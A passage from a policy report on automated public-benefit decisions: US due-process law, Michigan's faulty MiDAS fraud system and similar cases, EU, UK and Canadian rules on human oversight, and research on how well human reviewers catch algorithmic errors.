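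The Court was less convincing about the wait. The government conceded that people waited 10 to 11 months for a decision after requesting a hearing, and more than a year after their payments ended. According to figures put before the Court, the median disabled worker's family in 1965 had $940 in cash and other liquid assets, about four months' income. Eldridge's supporters added that Supplemental Security Income, the welfare programme for disabled people, used the same definition of disability, so someone wrongly found fit for work would fail that test too. The Court replied that food stamps and local welfare might help. It also noted that the poorest disabled workers were mostly on Supplemental Security Income already, which offered a hearing before payments ended.

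Brennan dissented, noting that in the meantime a lender had foreclosed on the Eldridges' home, a creditor had repossessed their furniture, and Eldridge, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed.

### The three factors and a tenant's rent

Suppose a disabled tenant pays $900 a month in rent and her only income is $1,400 a month in insurance payments. The agency stops the payments by mistake and takes 12 months to correct it. She will eventually receive $16,800, but by then she will have missed $10,800 in rent, and few landlords would wait that long. Her loss is the same as a welfare recipient's. But under Mathews, courts judge a procedure by how it works in most cases, so her rights depend on which programme pays her and not on whether she has savings.

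The second factor may count in favour of people whose payments stop because of software. The Court trusted Eldridge's agency partly because doctors had examined him. A match between two records is much weaker evidence, and the person concerned can often explain it in a sentence. Talking to them before the payment stops is therefore more useful than it would have been in Eldridge's case, and it costs less than a full hearing.

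Congress later softened the result for people in Eldridge's position. Someone whose disability insurance ends on medical grounds can now keep receiving it until a judge has heard the case, if she asks within 10 days of getting the notice.

### Ten days to keep the payment

Federal regulations apply the same idea to other programmes, including Medicaid, which pays for health care for people on low incomes. A state must usually give at least 10 days' notice before it cuts or ends Medicaid or SNAP benefits. The table shows what a person must do to keep her benefits during the dispute.

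| Programme | Deadline for keeping the help | If she loses the hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Medicaid | She asks for a hearing before the cut takes effect | The state may recover the cost of the extra care |
| SNAP | She asks within the notice period | She owes the extra benefits back |
| Disability insurance ended on medical grounds | She asks within 10 days of receiving the notice | She may have to repay, but can request a waiver |
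| Housing voucher | She asks by the date in the housing authority's notice | The authority stops paying her landlord |
| Public housing | She asks by the deadline in the authority's grievance procedure | The authority can go on to seek eviction |

The short deadline is easy to miss because there is also a longer one. A SNAP household has 90 days to ask for a hearing, and states can allow the same for Medicaid. A person who asks on day 30 still gets a hearing, but she doesn't receive the benefit while she waits. Maria found her notice ten days after her payment stopped. Under rules like these, she could still have had a hearing, but her payments would not have continued in the meantime.

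The prospect of repayment may also deter people from keeping their benefits while they appeal. Someone who keeps $300 a month in SNAP for five months and then loses the hearing owes $1,500. A claimant who is sure of her case should take that risk, but she cannot tell how strong her case is if the notice is vague.

The housing rules protect tenants more directly. When a housing authority wants to end a voucher because of something the family did or failed to do, it must offer a hearing before it stops paying the landlord. That should cover missed recertifications like those that led New York tenants to lose their subsidies. In public housing, a tenant who asks for a grievance hearing in time generally keeps her tenancy until the process is over, although authorities can exclude some cases involving crime from the grievance process.

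Continued payment also has limits. SNAP benefits continue only until the household's current certification period ends, so a dispute near the renewal date may bring little extra help. New applicants have no payment to continue. The Constitution does not require private landlords to give applicants a hearing, because due process restrains only the government.

### How Michigan's software found fraud

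MiDAS, Michigan's fraud-detection system for unemployment benefits, went live on 1 October 2013. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a contractor had recommended automation to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud" because they thought such a finding too harsh on claimants.

The software compared benefit payments with the wages that employers reported every quarter. If an employer had not broken the wages down by week, the software spread them evenly over all 13 weeks. If a man earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost his job and honestly claimed benefits for the other eight, the software would credit him with $500 in every week, so he would appear to have been working while he claimed. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance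 fraud determinations* (2017), which the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published partway through its later review of these cases, attributed 72 per cent of the reversals in one large batch to this averaging. Australia's Robodebt scheme began using averaged income in a similar way the year after Michigan stopped.

The software then sent the claimant a questionnaire about whether she had intentionally given false information and why she had believed she was entitled to benefits. If she picked "I needed the money" from the list of reasons, the software recorded intentional fraud, even if she had denied intentionally giving false information. It did the same if she said that someone else had filed her claim.

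Anyone who did not reply within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, was treated as guilty of fraud by default. Many people had little chance of replying. The software searched up to six years of past claims, so it sent questionnaires to people who had stopped claiming long before. People who had chosen to go paperless got the questionnaire in their online account, with an email that did not mention fraud. The agency did not record when letters came back as undeliverable, and the software kept sending letters to the same addresses.

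After a fraud finding, the state demanded the overpaid benefits, a penalty of up to four times that amount, and interest of 1 per cent a month. The claimant had 30 days to appeal. If she neither appealed nor paid, the state could take her tax refunds and then part of her wages.

Patti Jo Cahoo claimed benefits for about five and a half months in 2013. In May 2015 the agency found that she had committed fraud because she had not answered a questionnaire posted to her account a year earlier. It demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay $28,380 in penalties. She said she had not seen the questionnaire, but records showed that someone had opened her account 22 times in the meantime. Some missed questionnaires could therefore have been found, but failing to answer one is poor evidence of fraud.

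### How often the findings were wrong

The 93 per cent error rate usually quoted for MiDAS comes from a review of computer-made findings that became public in December 2016 (Associated Press, 2017). The agency's director was still using it in 2023 (Dale, 2023). The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives a lower figure from a larger review, which covered every fraud finding from the MiDAS period that nobody had appealed.

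| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer program | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| An investigator, after the program had raised the case | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All cases | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

Some claimants still owed money after a reversal. According to the agency, people in most of these cases had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to deceive anyone. A reversal still greatly reduced their debt, since someone overpaid $1,000 owed $5,000 plus interest if found guilty of fraud but only the $1,000 if the overpayment was a mistake.

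The investigators did better than the program, although they may have had different kinds of cases. They were still wrong almost half the time, perhaps because staff who took over a case could be using the same decision trees as the software. Gilman (2026) goes too far in *Code and Consequences* by writing that MiDAS made its accusations "without any human involvement". The people who sued over the system originally argued something similar but later dropped the argument. The share of decisions the software made alone depends on the definition. The agency estimated that about 15 per cent of findings met the claimants' description of automatic decisions, but in its own review it classed 64 per cent of the unappealed cases as resolved by computer.

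Only 4,955 cases, about 7 per cent of the total, had gone through the appeals process, so appeal statistics would have missed nearly all of the 44,100 findings that the state later reversed.

### Money seized and homes lost

By August 2017 the state was refunding more than $20.8 million. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that many of the claimants who sued had lost their homes to foreclosure. Others could no longer get a mortgage or sign a lease. Gilman reports that more than a thousand people declared bankruptcy and that some of them lost homes and jobs because of damaged credit scores. Neither Carr nor Gilman says how many homes were lost, and some of these families may have been in financial trouble before the accusation, since all of them had recently been out of work.

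Michigan turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. In a settlement announced in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the state agreed to have trained staff review every potential fraud case, to send notices of fraud findings by post as well as email, and not to collect money while an appeal was pending. These measures would have prevented much of the harm if they had been in place from the start.

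Compensation took much longer. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people could sue the state for damages over violations of its constitution. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that autumn, according to Bridge Michigan, and a court approved it in January 2024. The settlement covered about 3,000 people, who had waited nearly nine years. Payments averaged roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees, which was too little to buy back a home lost to foreclosure in 2014.

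### Why Goldberg did not settle the Michigan case

The federal claimants relied on Goldberg, and at first it helped them. In 2019 an appeals court, taking their allegations as true, held that any reasonable official would have known not to cut off benefits without notice and a hearing, and that using a computer made no difference.

The evidence later showed that none of the four remaining claimants had lost a benefit that the state was still paying. The state had used MiDAS to accuse them over old claims, and it took their money months or years later, after notices and a chance to appeal. In 2023, in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, the same appeals court held that Goldberg did not clearly cover this situation. It therefore granted two agency supervisors immunity, without deciding whether the notices were constitutional.

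The distinction makes legal sense, but it matters less to a tenant. A person who loses part of her wages from a new job can fall behind on rent, just like a person whose benefits stop. The state could not collect until the 30-day appeal period ended, but this did not protect people who learned of the finding after the deadline. The notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for a good reason.

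In 2020 the judge also refused to treat everyone's case together, because people had encountered MiDAS at different stages and suffered different losses. He thought that people found to have committed fraud only because they had not returned the questionnaire might have formed a suitable group. But he ruled that the claimants who came forward could not represent them, partly because those claimants had not listed the lawsuit in their bankruptcy papers. The state's own reviewers overturned every fraud finding based only on an unreturned questionnaire.

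### Tennessee's notices and hearings

Tennessee's Medicaid programme, TennCare, introduced a new eligibility system in 2019. People who had lost coverage sued in 2020, and Judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled largely in their favour in *A.M.C. v. Smith* in August 2024. He found that the state had ended coverage without considering every category under which a person might qualify, and he found fault with its notices and how it handled hearings. He concluded that the state had violated Medicaid law, the Americans with Disabilities Act and the constitutional right to due process.

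Unlike the four Michigan claimants, these families were relying on current benefits, so Goldberg was meant to protect people like them. But continued coverage depends on a request made before the cut takes effect, and a person who cannot tell from the notice why she no longer qualifies may not realise she should make one. She is also unlikely to notice that the software has overlooked a Medicaid category she has never heard of. The judgment came more than four years after the lawsuit began.

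### Failures in 71 court dockets

In *How Do Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, Gules-Guctas examined 71 federal and state court dockets from lawsuits challenging decisions that relied on algorithms in disability, unemployment or food assistance. She found that results departed from the law when legal requirements were wrongly turned into code, which she traced to flawed data, poor design choices or limits inherent in the system.

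Michigan had all of these problems. Its software used averaged wages, which were flawed data, and was designed to treat silence as fraud. It also could not establish whether a person had intended to deceive, which the legal definition of fraud required. Fixing the wage data alone would have left the other two faults in place. Gules-Guctas therefore calls for coordinated legal, organisational and technical oversight instead of repairs after each failure.

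Like appeal figures, court records cannot show how common such failures are, because they leave out everyone who did not sue.

Court cases don't usually bring quick relief either. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*, by Brown, Richardson and colleagues, reviewed a decade of these lawsuits and found mixed results. When claimants won, the relief almost always came late and could be temporary. One case concerned an Idaho tool that set budgets for disabled people's home care. It affected more than 4,000 people, many of whom had no idea why their budgets had shrunk. The judge found that the state had built the tool on a small, unrepresentative set of data, had not updated it every year as needed, and had no process for checking whether the budgets met people's needs. The state also would not give people a copy of the assessment form, so they could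 not check their own scores at a hearing.

People who lose care can also have to leave their homes. In Arkansas, a new algorithm cut Bradley Ledgerwood's paid care from 56 hours a week to 32, although his cerebral palsy had not changed. His parents provided the care, and the family began to consider whether he would have to move into a nursing facility.

*Naming And Blaming Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Gules-Guctas, 2023), an earlier study based on interviews and court documents, described ordinary benefit hearings as futile for challenging automated decisions. Claimants and their lawyers often could not identify the error until they sued, and success depended heavily on whether they could bring a due process claim. Gilman likewise considers individual hearings vital but inadequate against errors on this scale. Continued payment still helps claimants pay their rent, even if no one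 at the hearing understands the software.

### Automation ahead of the 2027 requirements

From 2027, many adults on Medicaid will have to show that they work, study or volunteer for enough hours, or that they are exempt. Many will also have to renew their coverage every six months instead of once a year, and SNAP is tightening its work rules. States are using AI for some of the extra administrative work. Axios reports that Florida's legislators put an AI system for checking SNAP eligibility in the 2027 budget, and that New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini to simplify how people submit information for unemployment claims. Some states are introducing chatbots to answer Medicaid recipients' questions about eligibility.

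Some of these tools are riskier than others. A chatbot that helps someone find the right form could keep them from wrongly losing benefits. Software that compares incomes could cause wrongful losses because, as Axios points out, a slight difference between the income figures on two applications can be enough to remove an eligible person from a programme.

More frequent checks also lead to more mistakes. If a state renews 100,000 people once a year and wrongly ends coverage for 2 per cent of them, 2,000 people lose it. With two renewals a year and the same error rate, almost 4,000 would. The state would then need roughly twice as many hearing officers to keep waiting times the same, unless fewer people appealed.

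The Medicaid work rules do require a check before coverage ends. If a state cannot confirm that someone meets the rules, it must notify her and give her 30 days to prove that she does or that she is exempt, and her coverage continues during that time. The state must also consider whether she qualifies on another basis and offer her a hearing. The 30 days are three times the usual notice period, and they leave time for software to find payroll records that spare her the paperwork. This process will work less well for someone who has irregular cash jobs or whose address on file is out of date.

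The legal right to a hearing is therefore keeping up with the new rules better than the practical safeguards. Amanda Renteria, who runs the non-profit Code for America, recommends trying new systems in small counties first and watching for sudden drops in the number of people who qualify. Both could reveal a fault before it reached the whole state. States that start in January 2027 have little time for a trial, and their staff will have to process proof of work from large numbers of people at once. New Zealand's ministry fell behind in the first year of its compulsory reviews, when far more people reported changes than it had expected.

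## European, British and Canadian rules on human oversight, and how well human reviewers catch errors

American due process sets when a hearing must take place, whether a clerk or a computer stopped the payment. European, British and Canadian rules depend on how the agency made the decision, and require a person to be involved where software played a large part. They differ on when that person must act, and several let that person wait until after the payment has stopped.

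### Decisions by software alone in EU law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Ending someone's housing benefit has such effects. The article covers decisions made by fixed rules as well as by AI.

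The right has exceptions for contracts and explicit consent, but in those cases the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A third exception, which suits benefits agencies better, lets a country authorise automated decisions by law if that law contains suitable safeguards. The safeguard is often a human review on request, or challenge-triggered review, which doesn't help a tenant who doesn't ask for it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) collected 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. About half restricted solely automated decisions in the style of the GDPR, and 12 of those explicitly let people ask for human intervention afterwards.

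An agency can also avoid Article 22 by having a member of staff take part in the decision. European data protection authorities say the involvement must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture", but it is hard to tell what counts as meaningful. If the brief check by Maria Keane's caseworker counts, even though nobody asked whose wage it was, Article 22 does not apply to her case.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. A European tenant whose landlord rejects her because of a score could use the same argument against the scoring company. By contrast, the American appeals court that ruled on CoreLogic in 2026 held that the landlord had caused the refusal in that case.

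### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies most of its requirements to AI systems it classes as high-risk, which Annex III lists by use. Point 5(a), reproduced in Statewatch's *High-risk systems under the AI Act*, covers AI that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 58*, part of the Act's preamble, includes housing assistance among these services and describes the people who depend on such help as vulnerable in relation to the authorities.

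Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily. Article 26 requires the agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

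Neither article requires anyone to examine each refusal or stopped payment before it takes effect. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, where two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers could have required a similar check before an agency ends a family's housing support, but they left the timing of any review to the agency.

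After a decision, Article 86 entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. An explanation could shorten the interval for someone who can't tell what went wrong, but it doesn't restore the payment or oblige the agency to look at the case again. A commentary published by AlgoSoc argues that the article may have limited practical effect, partly because the GDPR already contains an equivalent right.

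None of these protections is fully in effect yet. The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. Although Article 86 was not postponed, it covers only high-risk systems. The rule that classifies systems as high-risk was postponed, so claimants probably cannot rely on Article 86 until then either.

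A public authority whose system is already running on 2 December 2027 has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the system's design changes significantly, in which case the duties apply sooner. An agency that installs a benefits model in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without meeting Article 14.

The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the relevant standards by October 2026. Without standards, an agency would have had to guess what counts as an adequate override. But the delay harms people on benefits rather than the bodies that missed the deadlines.

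The same amendments changed two rules that affect reviewers. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level. Agencies may also, under strict conditions, process sensitive data such as ethnicity or health to check a system for bias. The European Union cited eligibility and risk-scoring tools as an example of where this is needed. Britain's DWP lacked the data to test its advances model fully. An EU agency will find it harder to cite missing data as a reason for incomplete testing, although the new rule does not require such tests.

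### Software that the AI Act may not cover

The AI Act would probably not cover much of the software behind the losses in Australia and New Zealand. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its output, and the preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. This would exclude a program that stops a payment when a date passes. The boundary is not entirely clear, because the European Union included "expert and knowledge-based systems" in its 2026 list of AI technologies. It is debatable whether the Act covers a tool like the Dutch city's Avola, which turns statutes into a chain of rules.

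*Rule-based versus AI-driven benefits allocation* compares how the GDPR and the AI Act treat rule-based and AI-driven systems in social security, and points out that the GDPR regulates personal data while the AI Act regulates AI. Stopping a claimant's benefits by default, with no human involved, can therefore breach the GDPR even if the AI Act doesn't cover it.

Software can also fall outside point 5(a) because of its purpose. European Commission guidance excludes a tool that only recommends which official should assess an application. That is sensible, since the choice of official seldom causes anyone to lose a home. A score that selects claims for a full review is a harder case, because an officer makes the decision but the score determines who faces the risk of a default stop.

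Private landlords are not public authorities, so point 5(a) doesn't cover their screening software either. Point 5(b) covers AI that evaluates creditworthiness and might apply to some tenant scores.

### Britain after the 2025 Act

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. The old rule prohibited significant decisions by software alone, with exceptions, whereas the new articles generally permit them if the organisation tells the person about the decision and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, remain more tightly restricted, although a law can still authorise them where there is a substantial public interest.

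A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, so a future government could decide that a brief check like the one in Maria's case is enough.

The new rule changes less for benefits decisions than for lettings. Since 1998, British social security law has allowed a computer to make decisions that would otherwise fall to an official, and the old Article 22 had an exception for decisions authorised by law. A letting agent, however, previously needed a contract or the applicant's consent to justify a rejection made by software alone. The applicant can ask for a human to review the decision afterwards, but someone else may already have signed the lease.

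Britain's clearest recent requirement to hear from a tenant before making a decision comes from the ordinary law of fairness, which the High Court applied when it ruled against the DWP's on-screen process for landlord payments. Data protection law would have been a weaker basis for that case because an official took part in every decision.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments. Before a department uses a system, it must complete a questionnaire about the likely effects and publish the result, which assigns the system to one of four levels. At levels I and II, where effects are expected to be minor or moderate and fairly easy to reverse, software can decide alone. At levels III and IV, where effects are expected to be serious and hard to reverse, the 2021 version, which Green quotes, requires "specific human intervention points"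 during the process, and "the final decision must be made by a human".

This requires human involvement before the decision, which none of the European or British provisions does for benefits. Losing a home is hard to reverse, so a system likely to have that effect should be rated level III or above. But a department might rate a one-month benefit suspension as brief and reversible because it can repay the money, overlooking that the claimant may be unable to pay rent in the meantime. The directive also does not bind provinces and municipalities, which run most social assistance and public housing in Canada.

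The table applies the rules to Maria's caseworker, on the assumption that each rule covers the software she used.

| Rule | When a human must act | Would Maria's caseworker have satisfied it? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Usually after the decision, if the person asks | Yes, if her check was more than a token gesture |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | At some point while the system is in use | Probably, if she was trained and could override the software |
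| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | After the decision, if the person asks | Yes, if her involvement was meaningful |
| Canadian directive, levels III and IV | Before the decision is final | Yes |

Maria could lose her payment under the European, British or Canadian rules. Her protection depends more on whether the person reviewing her file is likely to notice a mistake than on which law applies.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

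Human review did little to protect parents in the Dutch childcare benefits affair, which is behind much of the European debate. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to select applications for scrutiny, and it gave higher risk scores to people without Dutch nationality. An official then examined the selected applications, but *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that the official was not told why the model had chosen them. Parents who had made small mistakes had to repay the whole allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. The courts upheld this all-or-nothing rule until 2019, so the model was only part of the cause. In March 2017 a lawyer inside the tax authority warned that the authority had treated one group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them, and the National Ombudsman publicly criticised the authority that August. Parliament's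 inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The state was still working through compensation claims in 2025.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green, then at the University of Michigan, argues that most policies of this kind rest on an untested assumption that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong. The "vast majority" of the research he reviewed suggests that they can't do so reliably.

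Some reviewers trust the software too much. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. Explanations can make matters worse. The EDPS describes an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, in which wrong recommendations did the most damage when they came with a simple, readable explanation.

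Other reviewers override the software in the wrong cases. American judges often overrule an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and several studies found that judges were harsher towards Black defendants than white ones with the same score. Frequent overrides therefore don't prove that oversight is working, although some official guidance treats frequent agreement as a sign that the reviewer is only rubber-stamping the software's recommendations.

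Agencies also contradict themselves when they ask staff to spot a predictive model's bad predictions, because they adopted the model believing it predicts better than those staff.

### What happened when researchers tested reviewers

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published one of the largest recent tests of human oversight in 2025. According to the EDPS, the field experiments involved 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some made decisions without AI, some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others received recommendations from a system that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness, even when the employer had only implied what it wanted.

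These people were not benefits officials, and hiring involves more open-ended judgement than checking whether a wage exceeds a limit. But the finding about employers probably also applies to agencies that set targets for their staff.

In three Dutch experiments published in 2023, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested how people respond to advice from algorithms. The first gave 605 members of the public advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, and found that people were no more likely to follow the algorithm. The second, with 904 people, found the same, but participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned. The third tested 1,345 civil servants, who also showed no special deference to the algorithm and did not favour advice that matched stereotypes. The researchers suggested that the childcare benefits affair, then in the news, had made officials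 more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness may fade, and officials in other countries may not share it.

The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who take calls about child neglect see a risk score for each family. Because of a fault, the software showed wrong scores for some calls. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. Green acknowledges this study as an exception. The staff had other information, including what the caller had told them, and could notice when the score did not fit.

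Experience alone helps less. In a 2023 study reported by the EDPS, 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell sharply for experienced doctors as well as beginners.

A wider review partly supports both sides. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, and Gaube and colleagues cite their review as evidence that oversight can fail. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. But when people were better than the AI to begin with, the combination usually did better than either alone.

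This suggests asking what information a caseworker has that the software lacks. Most of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will offend again, which a reviewer cannot look up. But many people lose their benefits because of mistakes about facts that somebody could have checked the same day. Maria has a twin, Tom Evison had handed in his form, and Nathan Roberts was about to move out. A reviewer can get better information than the program had by ringing the claimant, but not by rereading the same screen.

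Officials who examined cases themselves have a mixed record. Services Australia's officials often disagreed with providers after talking to the jobseeker, but Michigan later reversed almost half of its investigators' unappealed fraud findings. Neither result shows what share of errors the officials caught, because nobody knows how many errors there were.

An agency could measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting cases with known errors among the real ones. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) explains that airports do this with baggage scanners, projecting images of fictional weapons onto the screen and telling staff at once whether they missed one. If a benefits agency added 100 invented cases of wrongly stopped benefits to its queue and found that reviewers had approved 60 of them, it would learn more about its own safeguard from that result than from any of these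 experiments.

### Blame, and proof before use

Green also objects that if the law treats the reviewer as the safeguard, a harmful decision looks like the reviewer's failure, and the managers who bought and designed the system can avoid criticism. After Detroit police arrested a man because of an obviously wrong facial recognition match, all three companies behind the technology blamed the officers. The police chief called it "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Austria's employment service praised its jobseeker algorithm as objective and precise, then described it as only a "second opinion" when people objected.

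British and American agencies have both responded by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when an organisation gives people the responsibility to prevent harm but not the power. The officials behind Australia's automatic cancellations had that responsibility without the power.

Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to explain in writing why it is appropriate for the decision, and provide evidence that it improves decisions and that the planned human oversight works. The agency would publish this justification and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it. Green argues that if the evidence is lacking, the agency should not use the algorithm, even with a human reviewer.

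This plan's weakness is that an agency can write a persuasive justification for almost anything. DEWR was confident that its automatic cancellations were lawful, and the DWP had a successful pilot for its housing benefit model. Outsiders would have to be able to challenge a justification, and the agency would have to repeat it when the law or the results change. This would also be slow, which is a drawback if the existing process is worse than the new one.

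### Amsterdam's trial of a welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam came closer than most governments to testing a system before using it. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw described the project in 2025. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation, which caseworkers already did. It hoped to investigate fewer people and treat them more equally.

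The designers gave the model 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and previous applications for benefits, and left out nationality, age and gender. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The city consulted outside experts and its own council of welfare clients, most of whose members opposed the idea. An official would investigate each flagged application, so no application could be refused because of a flag alone.

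The first version, trained on the records of about 3,400 past investigations, wrongly flagged applicants of non-Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. The team changed the weight of groups in the training data, which largely removed the gap in tests. In 2023 the city ran the model on real applications for three months and compared it with caseworkers.

The bias came back in a different form, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It also selected more people for investigation than the caseworkers did, but was no better at finding those who needed to be investigated. The city ended the project that November, after spending roughly half a million euros.

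Green's supporters can reasonably point out that applicants did not need human reviewers to protect them from a bad model, because the city never put it into permanent use. The outcome also shows that tests on old records are not enough, since the model looked fair until the city tried it on new applicants. But one failed pilot is weak evidence about whether a better model is possible. Ending it also left decisions to caseworkers, whose own choices may be biased in ways that nobody studies as closely.

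### The EDPS's four conditions

The EDPS accepts much of this criticism but still thinks oversight can work if organisations set it up properly. Its 2025 paper adopts four conditions from Sterz and colleagues:

- The system gives the reviewer a way to intervene and override it.
- The reviewer can see the information needed to judge the decision.
- The reviewer has real authority to disagree.
- The reviewer intends to protect people from harm, and the organisation does not push the other way.

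Each condition has gone unmet in at least one system. Australia's cancellation software had no override, the DWP's click-screen gave officials only the landlord's account, Polish jobcentre managers discouraged overrides, and Robodebt's targets worked against careful checking.

The EDPS also asks organisations to allow enough time for each review. Like Green, it rejects human oversight as a reason to deploy a faulty system. They differ in emphasis. Green thinks training and better design are unlikely to solve the problem and wants agencies to prove otherwise first, while the EDPS gives them a list of conditions to meet. Neither estimates how many errors a reviewer would catch if all four conditions were met.

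### Matching the review to the risk

Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, object to rules that apply the same safeguards whenever an agency uses AI. Using American unemployment insurance as an example, they place uses of AI on a spectrum. At one end, software turns a scanned letter into searchable text. Further along, it summarises documents, checks draft decisions for errors or groups similar cases. Near the other end, it marks claims as suspected fraud without further investigation, and at the far end it decides claims alone.

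A US federal memo, proposed in 2023 and finalised in March 2024, required impact assessments, public consultation and, where practicable, a right to opt out of AI for any system with a meaningful influence on benefits. If many claimants opted out of software that checks whether a form is blank, the agency would have to run two processes side by side, and everybody would wait longer. The final version narrowed the definition of covered systems but still used a single test to decide whether all the safeguards applied or none did. A 2025 memo from the Trump administration replaced it and also has a single category, "high-impact" AI.

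Delay is a serious harm in the existing system. Before the pandemic, American states paid 97 per cent of new unemployment claims on time, but the share fell below 60 per cent when applications surged. In 2022, nearly half of SNAP denials involved a wrong decision by a human or a faulty notice. A tenant whose application waits two months can also be evicted, and a rule that stops the agency from using software to start processing applications does not help her.

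Martin and colleagues want scrutiny to rise with a system's autonomy, and they take the idea of tailoring procedure to risk from *Mathews v. Eldridge*. Their argument works well for the least and most autonomous systems. Using text recognition doesn't require a hearing, and they accept that extensive safeguards suit a system like Michigan's.

In the middle of the range, a system's autonomy is a less reliable guide to how much review it needs. The DWP's housing benefit score made no decisions and New Zealand's review software had no discretion, yet in both systems people could lose money they were owed. It would be better for tenants if the level of review depended on whether money can stop, how soon, and whether anyone can undo the damage. Canada's levels come closer to this because they depend partly on how serious and reversible the effects are.

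Martin and colleagues also recommend that staff regularly check a random sample of a system's results, which they call a "human alongside the loop". The EDPS agrees that this can be practical where there are too many decisions to review individually, but warns that the checks happen after the decisions have taken effect and miss errors outside the sample. A monthly sample could have revealed Michigan's faulty fraud findings within weeks, but it would not have protected the first people accused.

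### Disagreements about evidence and about cost

Testing can show how often reviewers catch errors and whether training, more time or a call to the claimant improves the rate. A few months of results from tests with planted errors could settle much of the disagreement between Green and the EDPS. Testing could also answer much of Amsterdam's question about whether a model selects cases better and more fairly than caseworkers do.

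Experiments can show how many mistakes reviewers catch, but someone still has to decide how much an agency should spend to prevent one wrongful stop and keep a household's rent paid. For example, an agency might stop 10,000 payments a month, 500 of them by mistake. Checking them all first would cost £214,300 at £21.43 each, the amount the DWP once paid councils for a housing benefit review. If reviewers caught half of the mistakes, the agency would pay about £860 for each one it prevented. If they caught a tenth, it would pay nearly £4,300.

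Checking decisions before they take effect often burdens different people from those it protects. It takes agency staff time, means some payments go to people who are not entitled to them, and may lengthen the queue for new applicants. The agency loses much less by skipping the checks, because the tenant, her landlord and the local homelessness service bear most of the loss. Martin and colleagues worry mainly about applicants in the queue, and Green mainly about people whom a flawed system has already harmed, so they could agree on how often reviewers catch errors and still want different rules.

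Some people would want a human to decide even if the software made fewer mistakes, because they think a person should answer for taking away someone's income. Their argument is about what the state owes its citizens, so better experiments or cheaper reviews would not resolve it.

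## Ways to put a human check before the harm

An agency can protect a tenant's rent from a mistaken decision by having a person check the case earlier. It can also keep the check at the same stage and, until it is done, either continue payments or stop the landlord from acting. These approaches differ in what they cost, who pays and which delays they remove.

### Asking first: child benefit and the airline records

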